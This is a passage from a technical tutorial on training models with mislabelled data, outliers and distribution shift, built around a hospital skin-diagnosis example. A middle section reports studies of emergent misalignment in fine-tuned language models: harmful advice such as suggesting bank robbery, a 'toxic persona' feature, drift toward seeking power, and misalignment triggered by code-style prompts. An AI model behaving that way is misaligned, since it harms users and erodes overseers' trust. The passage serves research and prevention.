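No method was reliably better than plain training. Ma and colleagues then modified DISC, a method that selects examples by the network's confidence and corrects the labels of some of the others. They gave each class its own confidence threshold so that rare classes could stay in, and added label smoothing and the extra term from symmetric cross-entropy. Accuracy over the last passes rose from 45.2% to 57.2% on DRTiD, from 54.0% to 68.5% on Kaggle DR+ and from 31.4% to 40.7% on CheXpert, the best result on all three. The modified DISC therefore resists memorisation well, but on DRTiD plain training with early stopping was still about one percentage point more accurate.

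### Choosing a method

An audit shows which errors are common, and the class counts show which classes are rare. The table gives a first choice for noise rates of roughly 20% to 50%:

| Errors and classes | Whole network trained | Frozen backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread errors, similar class sizes | DivideMix, or plain training with early stopping | Early-learning regularisation |
| Evenly spread errors, some rare classes | Plain training with early stopping | Early-learning regularisation |
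| Confusable-class errors, similar class sizes | DivideMix or Co-teaching | Early-learning regularisation |
| Confusable-class errors, some rare classes | Plain training or symmetric cross-entropy, with early stopping | Agreement cascade or label smoothing |

The right-hand column is the less certain of the two because it rests mostly on one study with planted errors and two data sets. If fewer than about 10% of the labels are wrong, plain training from pre-trained weights is a sensible default, with label smoothing if the model is overconfident. An engineer should compare any chosen method against plain training with early stopping on a set of correctly labelled examples, and the comparison should include the share of cases recognised in every class. Co-teaching, for example, had an overall accuracy of 68% but missed every squamous cell carcinoma.

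Hospital A has many melanomas labelled atypical mole and probably few examples of its rarer diagnoses, so its data would belong in the last row, where the special methods help least.

### When to relabel instead

Relabelling is usually better when the wrong labels are few enough for experts to check. At a minute each, the 800 flagged photographs at hospital A would take one dermatologist about 13 hours. For the ostracods, the vote among cross-validated models flagged about 1,000 images to check. It found 566 of the 795 faulty images (71%), and 56% of the images it flagged were faulty.

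Relabelling is most worthwhile for rare classes, because training methods handle them worst and there are few examples to check. Li and Wang count 239 dermatofibromas in ISIC2019, which a dermatologist could review in an afternoon. The review should also cover photographs with other labels that the model flags as possible members of the rare class, because some of its members will have been mislabelled. Relabelling is also the only real remedy when most of the labels in a class are wrong, since the network then learns the error as the common pattern.

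The calculation is different for Clothing1M, which has about 385,000 wrong labels. Even if a detector could find exactly those, correcting them at a minute each would take about 6,400 hours. The classes are everyday clothes, so DivideMix's 5.7-point gain takes only computing time. It is still worth paying to have the labels of a few thousand photographs checked, because without them nobody can tell whether the gain is real.

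## Fine-tuning a language model on partly wrong answers

Suppose hospital A also wants a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their skin. The usual way to build one is fine-tuning, in which an engineer takes a language model already trained on a large share of the web and trains it further on a few thousand questions with example answers. Some of those answers will be wrong, and a wrong answer can change more of the model's behaviour than a wrong class label can.

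### What a model learns from a wrong answer

A wrong class label is one piece of information, such as "atypical mole" where "melanoma" belongs, but a wrong answer may run to a hundred words, and training raises the probability of each of them. If an answer tells a patient to ignore a bleeding mole, the model can lower its loss by memorising that answer for that question. It can also become more like a careless adviser in general, which makes every careless answer in the data more probable. Careless answers all push the model in the same direction, so their effects don't cancel as those of random label errors mostly do. The small models in the arithmetic studies had no examples of careless advisers to imitate, but a model trained on the web has many in its training data.

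The result can be emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour on unrelated questions after training on a narrow subject. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security holes. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model fine-tuned on wrong car maintenance advice. When asked for ten ways to get money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank first.

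In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and it became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models and matched them to web pages about villains and domination.

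Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers of its own. It received only a score for each answer, with no wrong answers to copy, and still became misaligned on unrelated subjects.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does not count a bad answer after fine-tuning as emergent misalignment if it falls within the training subject or is bad only because the model has become less capable. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) turns this into a test, in which an answer counts only if it lies outside the training subject and a language model scores it below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

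### How much wrong data it takes

Three studies varied the share of wrong answers in a training set of 6,000 examples. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code, finance, health and legal answers. They report in their abstract that 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance on the subject the model was trained on, but their detailed results show little damage at that level. The table gives the percentage of answers to 100 questions from the same subject that a language model judged poor or dangerous, after training with obvious errors. The last column gives the percentage of harmful answers to questions unrelated to finance, after training with subtle errors in finance.

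| Wrong answers in training | Code | Finance | Legal | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 57% | 41% | 5% |
| 90% | 49% | 84% | 90% | 39% |

The number of excellent answers did fall at low doses. The judge rated 89 of the original model's finance answers excellent, but only 16 after training with 10% wrong answers, 14 with 25% and 17 with 50%. Since the number hardly depended on the dose, fine-tuning itself may have caused the drop, perhaps by teaching the model a plainer style. Ouyang and colleagues never fine-tuned a model on correct answers only, so their experiment cannot show whether it did.

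Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers in the same way and tested GPT-4o on 44 questions chosen to bring out harmful behaviour. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the training answers were wrong, and with insecure code, when 75% were. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% wrong answers, when the models still gave no misaligned answers.

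Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used the most careful design of the three. Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical answers of which 0% to 100% were subtly harmful. Each was compared with the same model trained on the correct answers to the same questions. The main test had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would turn down extra resources or influence that its task did not need. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this setting on and off. The first two columns of figures show the change, in percentage points, in how often Qwen turned the offer down:

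| Harmful answers in training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, on | Harmful medical answers, off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% | 100% |

The internal reading measures how far the model's activity has moved in a direction associated with power-seeking, as a share of the movement when all the training answers were harmful. It rose steadily with the share of harmful answers. With reasoning on, Qwen's answers did not change detectably until 90% of the training answers were harmful. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, behaved much like Qwen with reasoning off.

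A few sentences of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change. At 75% harmful answers, the drop was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens (word pieces) of it. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so as far as Kaplan could tell, it did not conceal bad intentions. Reasoning may hide the change because the training examples contained none, and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. It may also bring back the effects of the original safety training. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, they seemed to hide some of the change, but much less than real reasoning did.

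### Why the thresholds disagree

The kind of wrong answer matters a great deal. Bad health advice is closer to harming people than insecure code is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models entirely on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both of two runs. Those two were among the largest, with 235 and 671 billion parameters. Larger models were also more susceptible to bad medical data, but Kaplan's results show that small models are susceptible to bad advice too.

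Whether subtle or obvious errors do more harm can depend on the share of wrong answers. When 90% of the finance answers used for fine-tuning were wrong, Ouyang and colleagues found that the model gave harmful answers to 39% of unrelated questions if the errors were subtle and 23% if they were obvious. When 75% were wrong, the rates were 5% for subtle errors and 10% for obvious ones.

The percentage of wrong answers in the training data is at best a rough guide to their effect, because even wrong answers of the same kind can differ in influence. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. They estimated each example's influence by comparing its gradient with the gradient that makes misaligned answers more likely. Training on a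 well-chosen 5% of the examples gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another 5% gave only 20%. The most influential examples also differed between models. A random 5%, or about 300 examples, caused as much misalignment as the full set when no correct answers were mixed in.

How a model is tested can also change the threshold. Ouyang and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next word, so misaligned answers that would appear in one conversation out of ten can go unseen. They found no misalignment from insecure code at any proportion they tested, whereas Wang and colleagues found some at 75%.

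A model can also behave well on general questions and badly on questions that resemble its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. With 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when they asked for the answers as Python code. A model trained with only 20% insecure code still gave 22% misaligned answers when asked for Python code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

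### Wrong preference labels

Many developers also train on preferences. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In the usual (Bradley–Terry) model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores r:

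P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A wrong preference label names the worse answer as the better one. If people would choose the better answer with probability p, and a share τ of the labels are swapped at random, the recorded labels choose it with probability (1 − τ)p + τ(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.2, this is 0.77. When σ(score difference) is fitted to this probability, where σ is the logistic function, the better answer still gets the higher score, but the difference shrinks from 2.9 to 1.2.

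*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a collection of about 160,000 preferences between pairs of answers that Anthropic released, after some of the labels were swapped. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced the share of pairs that the models ranked correctly by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average difference between the scores of the two answers halved at about 16% swapped labels for one reward model and 33% for another. With half the labels swapped, the scores followed answer length, so training a language model on them would have optimised length.

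Label noise seems to harm safety preferences less than most others. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the labels with arbitrary ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 84.3% to 75.7%. Accuracy on its safety questions stayed above 74% in every condition except fully random labels. These measurements cover only the reward model. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that later training amplifies the reward model's errors, because the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

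Nobody knows exactly how many preferences in HH-RLHF are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that wrong labels are common in public preference data, whoever supplied them. *RLTHF* (2025) swapped the 25% of labels that a reward model disagreed with, and a language model trained on the result improved more than one trained on the original labels. Some labels may not express an opinion at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from its data, which reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts.

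### Auditing and repairing HH-RLHF

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited HH-RLHF without training a model first:

1. For each preference, find the 15 most similar prompts in the data.
2. Ask a language model how probable the recorded choice is, first alone and then with each of the 15 as a worked example.
3. Flag the preference if the examples change that probability unusually far in either direction compared with its neighbours. A large fall suggests that the label contradicts similar cases. A large rise usually means that the recorded choice looked implausible to begin with.
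4. Pair each flagged preference with the neighbour that contradicts it most, and have a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decide whether either label is wrong.

An audit flagged 8,500 training preferences and found 3,873 wrong ones among these and their neighbours. Gemini labelled 32% of the flagged preferences as wrong, compared with 15% of a random sample. The 15% rate suggests that the audit missed most of the errors in the data set.

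In the test set, the same procedure found 191 errors among 8,552 preferences. In one, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving, and the recorded choice suggests trying to drive as a test, while the rejected answer suggests a bus or a taxi. Three language models disagreed with the recorded choice on 73% to 83% of the 191 errors, compared with about 37% of the whole test set. But the number of errors depends on the judge. When Song and colleagues had two more models check the verdicts, all three judges agreed on only 38 errors.

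They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different versions of the data, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The table shows how often it preferred the right answer. The last row covers 142 test errors with the labels reversed.

| Test set | Original training data | Confirmed errors reversed or deleted | Everything flagged deleted |
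|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.45% | 68.96% | 68.79% |
| Repaired | 69.18% | 69.77% | 69.71% |
| Repaired errors only | 69.01% | 70.42% | 72.54% |

Repairing the test set raised the original model's score by 0.7 points, slightly more than repairing the training data did. The largest gain in the last row, 3.5 points, amounts to five preferences. Each version had only one full training run, although a partial repeat with five random seeds also scored higher with the repaired data. The gains may be small partly because the model had largely ignored the wrong labels. After training on the original data, it agreed with only 41% of the confirmed errors, compared with 71% of clean preferences.

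### Checks before and after fine-tuning

Before training its chatbot, hospital A can have dermatologists read a random sample of the answers and note which errors could harm a patient. Software can help search the rest. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice, WildGuard, an existing safety classifier, gave a random bad answer a higher harm score than a random good one 99.98% of the time. A language model had been told to write that bad advice, so real mistakes will probably be harder to spot.

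The hospital should also train a second chatbot with the doubtful answers corrected, keeping the number of examples and the settings the same. Training on correct answers can itself weaken a model's safety. Kaplan's Llama refused 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests after training only on correct medical advice. Comparing the two chatbots separates this effect from that of the wrong answers. The tests would be:

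1. Ask both chatbots medical questions that were not in the training data.
2. Ask unrelated questions that could bring out harmful behaviour, sampling several answers to each.
3. Repeat the unrelated questions in the format and vocabulary of the training data.
4. If the model can reason before answering, repeat everything with reasoning off.
5. Run each chatbot twice, to see how much the results vary by chance.

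Kaplan calculates that telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Internal readings can reveal a change sooner, but they also change after harmless training. In Qwen, training on correct advice caused most of the change in the power-seeking reading, and the harmful answers added about half as much.

If the chatbot fails, an earlier saved version may be better. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared late in training, and that stopping before it kept an average of 93% of what the models had learned. Those models were learning to write insecure code, so the hospital would have to measure how much useful skill an earlier version of its chatbot keeps. Further training on correct answers is another option. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment they measured in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure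 code. But Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers to code-like prompts after training on 10,000 examples of good conversation, so the hospital should repeat the third test after either repair.

For preference data, the test set is the best place to start, since it is small enough for people to check by hand. The team should also track the average difference in scores, because accuracy barely changes at low error rates. If the team deletes suspicious preferences from the training set, it should keep prompts that have few similar neighbours, as Song and colleagues did, to avoid removing rare but legitimate questions.

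## Dealing with outliers in the training data

Hospital A can correct a wrong label, but it has no correct label for a photograph of scabies because scabies is not among its ten diagnoses. Suppose the training set contains 60 such photographs, most of them labelled eczema. The harm they do depends on how closely they resemble the ten known diagnoses and how plausible their labels are. Even if they barely affect accuracy on those diagnoses, they may teach the network to diagnose scabies as eczema with high confidence.

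### What an outlier teaches a network

A single extreme value can distort an average. If nine skin moles measure 6 mm and somebody enters the tenth as 600 mm, the average is 65.4 mm. Every measurement affects the average because it is a single number. A large network, however, can fit an odd example separately and leave its other predictions almost unchanged, as long as the example looks different from the rest.

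The last layer shows why. It scores each diagnosis by multiplying the photograph's representation h(x) with a list of weights for that diagnosis and adding up the products. A training step on a photograph x labelled eczema adds η(1 − p) h(x) to the eczema weights, where p is the current probability of eczema and η is the step size. The eczema score of any other photograph x′ then changes by:

Δz(x′) = η (1 − p) h(x) · h(x′)

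The product h(x) · h(x′) is large when the two representations are similar and zero when they have nothing in common. A photograph of a referral letter labelled eczema therefore has almost no effect on photographs of skin. A photograph of scabies labelled eczema raises the eczema score of photographs that look like eczema, where it should be high anyway, but one labelled acne raises their acne score, which does harm. A melanoma labelled atypical mole does the most harm, because it resembles the other melanomas. The formula ignores how each training step changes earlier layers, but it predicts the order of harm in most of the experiments.

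### Foreign pictures in controlled experiments

In *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels* (2014), Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 with random pictures from a collection of about 75,000 classes and gave those pictures random labels. Even a large number of these outliers did not significantly reduce a plain network's accuracy. On ImageNet, they kept 600,000 correctly labelled photographs and added up to 1.2 million outliers, and the plain network again performed well.

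In 2017, Rolnick and colleagues trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 diluted with randomly labelled pictures from different sources. Pictures from CIFAR-100 reduced accuracy about half as much as mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-10 itself, and pictures of random pixels did not reduce it at all.

Both studies added outliers to a fixed number of correct examples. Ortego and colleagues instead replaced correct examples, so the network also had fewer good pictures to learn from. They used 100 classes of small ImageNet pictures, and either changed the label or swapped the picture for one from another 900 classes. The table gives the best accuracy that a network trained with mixup reached:

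| Share of examples changed | Wrong label, known class | Foreign picture |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, at random | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| 80%, at random | 38.9% | 47.4% |
| 30%, similar classes | 67.1% | 66.1% |
| 50%, similar classes | 52.0% | 60.6% |

Foreign pictures did less harm in three of the four rows. Ortego and colleagues explain that a foreign picture similar to its label's class can still help the network learn useful features. Such pictures are also common in practice. Most of the examples their method flagged in WebVision, a collection of labelled web images, were foreign.

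The order of harm is similar when a network predicts a number. *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) divides the range of answers into fragments and trains on pairs of them, so an example is foreign if its true value lies outside the pair. Foreign examples did considerably less harm than examples whose labels were swapped within the pair. "Foreign" has a looser meaning here, since the true answer is still on the scale.

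### Random labels on a large set of outliers

Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, tested whether outliers could be useful. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, adding 128 extra pictures to every batch of 128 training pictures. In one version, the extra pictures came from 300,000 random photographs without any CIFAR classes. In the other, they were artificial pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each extra picture had a fixed random label.

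With clean training labels, a small set of images from outside the known classes lowered accuracy, but this effect disappeared as the set grew. With 40% symmetric label noise, a large enough set of these images raised accuracy above that of plain training. Randomly labelled images of known classes lowered accuracy in both cases, regardless of how many there were.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the outliers use up the network's spare capacity. A network takes longer to memorise more examples, so a large set of outliers delays it in memorising the wrong labels in the training data. Their measurements support this, as the loss on the wrong labels fell more slowly when there were more outliers. Another reason a small set is worse is that the network sees each outlier more often, which gives it far more chances to memorise the label. With the batch sizes used, the network sees about ten million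 outliers over 200 passes, or each picture about 33 times if there are 300,000 of them and 1,000 times if there are 10,000.

This led them to draw a new random label for each outlier in every pass, so that the network can never finish memorising them. The accuracies are averages over the last five passes:

| Fault in CIFAR-10 | Plain training | With randomly relabelled outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric noise | 86.9% | 91.1% |
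| 50% symmetric noise | 69.5% | 82.5% |
| 40% confusable-class noise in five classes | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| 40% picture-dependent noise | 68.4% | 85.4% |
| 40% of pictures replaced by CIFAR-100 pictures | 88.5% | 91.5% |

Plain training did better with 40% outlier images than with 20% wrong labels. The usual remedies for wrong labels helped little against outliers. In the last row of the table, co-teaching reached 89.9% accuracy and forward correction only 85.5%.

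Averaging over the last passes makes plain training look worse, because the network has memorised wrong labels by then. On Clothing1M, adding outliers improved the result by 4.2 points at the last pass, but by only 2.3 points when each network was measured at its best pass. Early stopping would therefore probably have closed part of the gap in the table.

The capacity explanation predicts slower memorising, but other mechanisms could slow it too. Wei and colleagues name another limit, that their labels were unrelated to the pictures. In a real data set, somebody labelled the scabies photograph eczema because it looked like eczema, and 60 such photographs all push the model towards the same mistake.

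### Outliers that resemble a known class

Outliers can help training when they are labelled consistently. In *Unlocking the Power of Open Set*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 80% of the classes in a data set and then used it to classify pictures from the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, it classified nearly all the dogs as cats. On handwritten digits, it classified sevens as twos but spread the threes over several digits. They then added the pictures from the unseen classes that received high scores to the training set, labelled with the class the network had chosen, and retrained. Accuracy on the known classes rose significantly, and the gain was larger on a bigger data set, Tiny-ImageNet.

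Class expansion widens a class to include outliers, so that the class "cat", for example, grows to include dogs. Its proponents think the wider class gives the network a more general representation. In their comparison, the network retrained this way did better, but it also had more pictures to learn from, which may account for some of the gain.

Their full method treats similar and dissimilar outliers differently. It starts with an existing method that finds the examples with correct labels and gives each doubtful one its most similar known class. It keeps that class if the picture's representation is close to the average for the class. It uses the remaining pictures only as contrast, training the network to keep the known classes away from them. The table shows accuracy on a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 of the 100 classes are foreign and some of the other labels are wrong:

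| Treatment of doubtful examples | 20% symmetric noise | 40% confusable-class noise |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method only | 70.5% | 62.4% |
| All assigned to known classes | 72.9% | 64.3% |
| Similar ones assigned, the rest removed | 75.9% | 66.7% |
| Similar ones assigned, the rest used as contrast | 77.2% | 68.5% |

Assigning every doubtful picture to a known class was clearly worse than being selective. Using the dissimilar pictures instead of removing them added only 1.4 and 1.8 points, and this gain is uncertain because each figure comes from a single random seed.

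All these figures measure accuracy on known classes, which class expansion does not lower. At hospital A, however, class expansion would make the network confidently diagnose scabies as eczema. The patient might then get a steroid cream, which does not kill the mites that cause scabies.

### Detecting outliers by their scores

A network can make a high-confidence prediction on an input from outside its training distribution even if its training data contained no outliers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier for cats and dogs learns only features that distinguish the two. If an aeroplane has some of those features, the classifier may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence.

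Most detectors compute a number from the network's output and reject inputs for which it is low. The simplest uses the highest softmax probability. Another is the energy score, which Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, include among the detectors they test. It adds up the exponentials of all the scores and takes the logarithm:

energy score = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

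Take a network with only three diagnoses, which gives a clear case of eczema the scores 1 for melanoma, 1 for mole and 6 for eczema. The exponentials are 2.7, 2.7 and 403.4, and they add up to 408.9. The highest probability is 403.4/408.9, or 0.99, and the energy score is the logarithm of 408.9, or 6.0. Here is the same calculation for three other invented photographs:

| Photograph | Scores (melanoma, mole, eczema) | Highest probability | Energy score |
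|---|---|---|---|
| Clear eczema | 1, 1, 6 | 0.99 | 6.0 |
| Melanoma or mole, hard to tell | 6, 6, 1 | 0.50 | 6.7 |
| Referral letter | −4, −4, 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Scabies that looks like eczema | 0, 1, 6 | 0.99 | 6.0 |

The highest probability ranks the second and third photographs incorrectly. It is low for an ordinary lesion that is hard to diagnose and high for a letter, because it depends only on the differences between the class scores. The energy score also depends on their overall level and ranks both photographs correctly. Neither measure can detect the scabies, because the model's output for it is almost the same as for real eczema.

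Detectors that use the network's representation can fail on such cases as well. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. A detector that measures the distance between an input's representation and those of the known classes had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' representations lay among those of the cats. In larger networks, choosing the right directions in the representation improved this detector by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of outliers made detection worse on others, so an engineer would need to know in advance which outliers to expect.

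Even a perfect outlier detector would miss ordinary mistakes, such as a melanoma that the network takes for a mole, because the melanoma is not an outlier. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on 27 test sets and found that testing detectors on outliers does not show which one is best at catching the network's errors. They recommend fitting a detector only to the training examples that the network classifies correctly.

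### Removing outliers

Removal is the obvious treatment when a dermatologist has already identified the outliers. Software has to find them first, and Zhao and colleagues do it like this:

1. Keep the examples whose label agrees well with the network's prediction.
2. Make a slightly altered and a strongly altered copy of each remaining picture, and compare the network's top predictions for the two.
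3. If the predictions differ, treat the picture as foreign and remove it.
4. If they agree and the network is confident, replace the label with its prediction. Ignore the other pictures.

On the same kind of CIFAR-100 data, with 20 foreign classes, the method reached 67.3% at 20% symmetric noise, against 67.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison. It led by more at 50% symmetric noise (61.6% against 58.5%) but trailed at 40% confusable-class noise (59.8% against 61.2%). Because the method changes several things at once, these figures do not isolate the effect of removal.

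The third step works best for outliers that confuse the network. A scabies photograph that looks like eczema in both copies would pass this step, and the fourth step would then confirm the label "eczema". Software that removes outliers can also delete rare but correct examples.

The early evidence for giving outliers special treatment came from weaker networks. The method in *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018) beat plain training by a large margin when 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images were outliers. Plain training later reached 88.5% accuracy in a similar test by Wei and colleagues, which left less room for improvement.

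Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave outliers their own class instead of deleting them. They extended the transition matrix with a row for outliers, whose labels are spread evenly over the known classes. This row alone is not enough, because the model can fit these labels equally well by assigning a picture to the outlier class or by giving every known class the same probability. They therefore added some pictures known to be outliers and labelled them as such. On 200,000 web pictures, about half of them outliers, this reduced the error only from 19.2% to 18.8%.

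### Training towards equal probabilities

Outlier exposure uses foreign examples to teach a network when to be unsure. At hospital A it would work as follows:

1. Collect photographs that certainly show none of the ten diagnoses, such as confirmed scabies, and take away their labels.
2. Add some of them to every batch of ordinary photographs.
3. Train on the usual cross-entropy for the ordinary photographs, plus λ times a second loss for the outliers, −(1/K) Σ_k log p(k), where K is the number of diagnoses and λ sets the weight.
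4. In use, reject photographs whose highest probability is below a threshold.

The second loss is lowest when all diagnoses have the same probability. In the three-diagnosis example, the scabies photograph has a loss of about 3.7, and equal probabilities would reduce it to 1.1. Three scores of 6 give the same loss as three scores of 1, although their energy scores are 7.1 and 2.1. After this training, the highest probability is therefore a more natural detection score than the energy score.

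On average, the random labels of Wei and colleagues have the same effect as outlier exposure. If each of ten labels is equally likely, the average push on the score of class k is 0.1 − p(k) under both methods. But outlier exposure always pushes in the same direction, so the network can meet its objective and then memorise wrong labels. With 40% symmetric noise, accuracy was 77.9% with plain training, 78.1% with outlier exposure and 86.3% with the changing random labels.

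Outlier exposure greatly improved detection. The table shows results for networks that Wei and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, using the highest probability as the score. The last two columns give FPR95, the share of outliers that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary pictures.

| Outliers in the test | AUROC, plain | AUROC, outlier exposure | Passing, plain | Passing, outlier exposure |
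|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 87.3% | 94.9% | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| Scenes (far) | 87.4% | 97.6% | 50.8% | 10.1% |
| Textures (far) | 88.0% | 99.1% | 48.1% | 2.4% |
| House numbers (far) | 92.7% | 99.2% | 21.0% | 1.6% |

More than a fifth of the near outliers still passed. An average over many test sets hides this, because most of the sets contain far outliers. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) criticises the usual tests for relying on far outliers. Telling similar classes apart is closer to the problems that safety-critical systems face than telling cats and cars from bedrooms and towers.

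Equal probabilities may also be the wrong target for a near outlier. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang et al., 2026) argues that the target for a school bus should give "truck" a higher probability than "cat". The method divides the network's scores for an outlier by a number T greater than 1 and uses the softmax of the result as the target. With T = 5, scores of 1, 1 and 6 become 0.2, 0.2 and 1.2, and the target is 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The network learns T during training, which also pushes the target probabilities towards being equal.

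Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, this lowered FPR95 by 2.4% for near outliers and 2.5% for far outliers on CIFAR-10, by 0.6% and 9.1% on CIFAR-100, and by 2.0% and 2.1% on a 200-class version of ImageNet. The reduction was never larger for near outliers, although it should have been if the benefit came mainly from preserving similarity to known classes.

*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) trains the network on classes to which an outlier does not belong, which are much easier to identify than a correct one. From a scabies photograph, for example, the network might learn only that the image does not show melanoma.

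Li and colleagues, however, argue that outlier exposure leaves the basic problem unsolved, because the detector still measures how unsure the network is about the known classes, rather than whether the input belongs to none of them. A network that has learned to be unsure about unfamiliar pictures may also be unsure about a familiar diagnosis photographed under yellow light. *RankOOD* (2025), a detector based on how the network ranks the classes, beat every outlier-exposure method in its comparison on far outliers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Collecting outliers may therefore be unnecessary if only far ones matter.

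### Choosing a treatment

| Treatment | Accuracy on known classes | Near outliers in use | Far outliers in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Little change if few are removed | No protection | No protection |
| Keep the given label | Small loss, larger if labels are random | Likely to be confidently misdiagnosed | Depends on the detector |
| Train towards equal probabilities | Little change | Better detection, with many still missed | Much better detection |
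| Assign the nearest known class | Gains in a few experiments | Accepted as that class | Unsuitable |

Assigning an outlier to the nearest class makes sense only where confusing that class with its true class would do no harm, for example when a shop sorts photographs of clothes and a poncho ends up among the shawls. It is a bad choice for medical diagnoses that require different treatments.

For hospital A, far outliers such as referral letters are hardly worth much effort, since they are easy to delete and a detector can usually catch new ones. The 60 scabies photographs matter more. If hospital B sees scabies every week, it is best to collect more photographs and add scabies as an eleventh diagnosis. Otherwise, the hospital can use about 40 of the 60 for outlier exposure, together with photographs of other conditions outside its list, and keep the other 20 for testing.

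The test should also include conditions that were not in the exposure set, since some new patients will have them. Twenty photographs give only a rough estimate. If four of them pass the detector, the true share could be from about 6% to 44%. The hospital should also compare accuracy on hospital B's phone pictures before and after outlier exposure, because the training could improve detection but make the model less accurate for ordinary patients there.

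## Measuring a shift between training data and use

Hospital B's phone pictures show diagnoses on hospital A's list, so they are not outliers. A model trained at hospital A may still do badly on them, and hospital A cannot detect this by testing on its own photographs. Suppose hospital A sets aside 1,000 of its photographs, trains on the rest and measures 91% accuracy on the 1,000. As Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line*, this score applies only to new samples from exactly the same distribution. The 1,000 photographs come from the same cameras, doctors and patients as the training photographs, so both sets share hospital A's peculiarities.

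### How a shift damages a model

In the earlier example, hospital A's doctors put rulers beside 80% of melanomas and 5% of other lesions. Plain training teaches the model to use the rulers because this lowers the loss, and it also raises the held-out score. When there is no ruler, the model multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 0.21 (0.20/0.95). Suppose hospital B never uses rulers. If a lesion's appearance alone gives a 60% probability of melanoma, the odds are 1.5. The model multiplies them by 0.21, which lowers the probability to about 24%, so it misses the melanoma.

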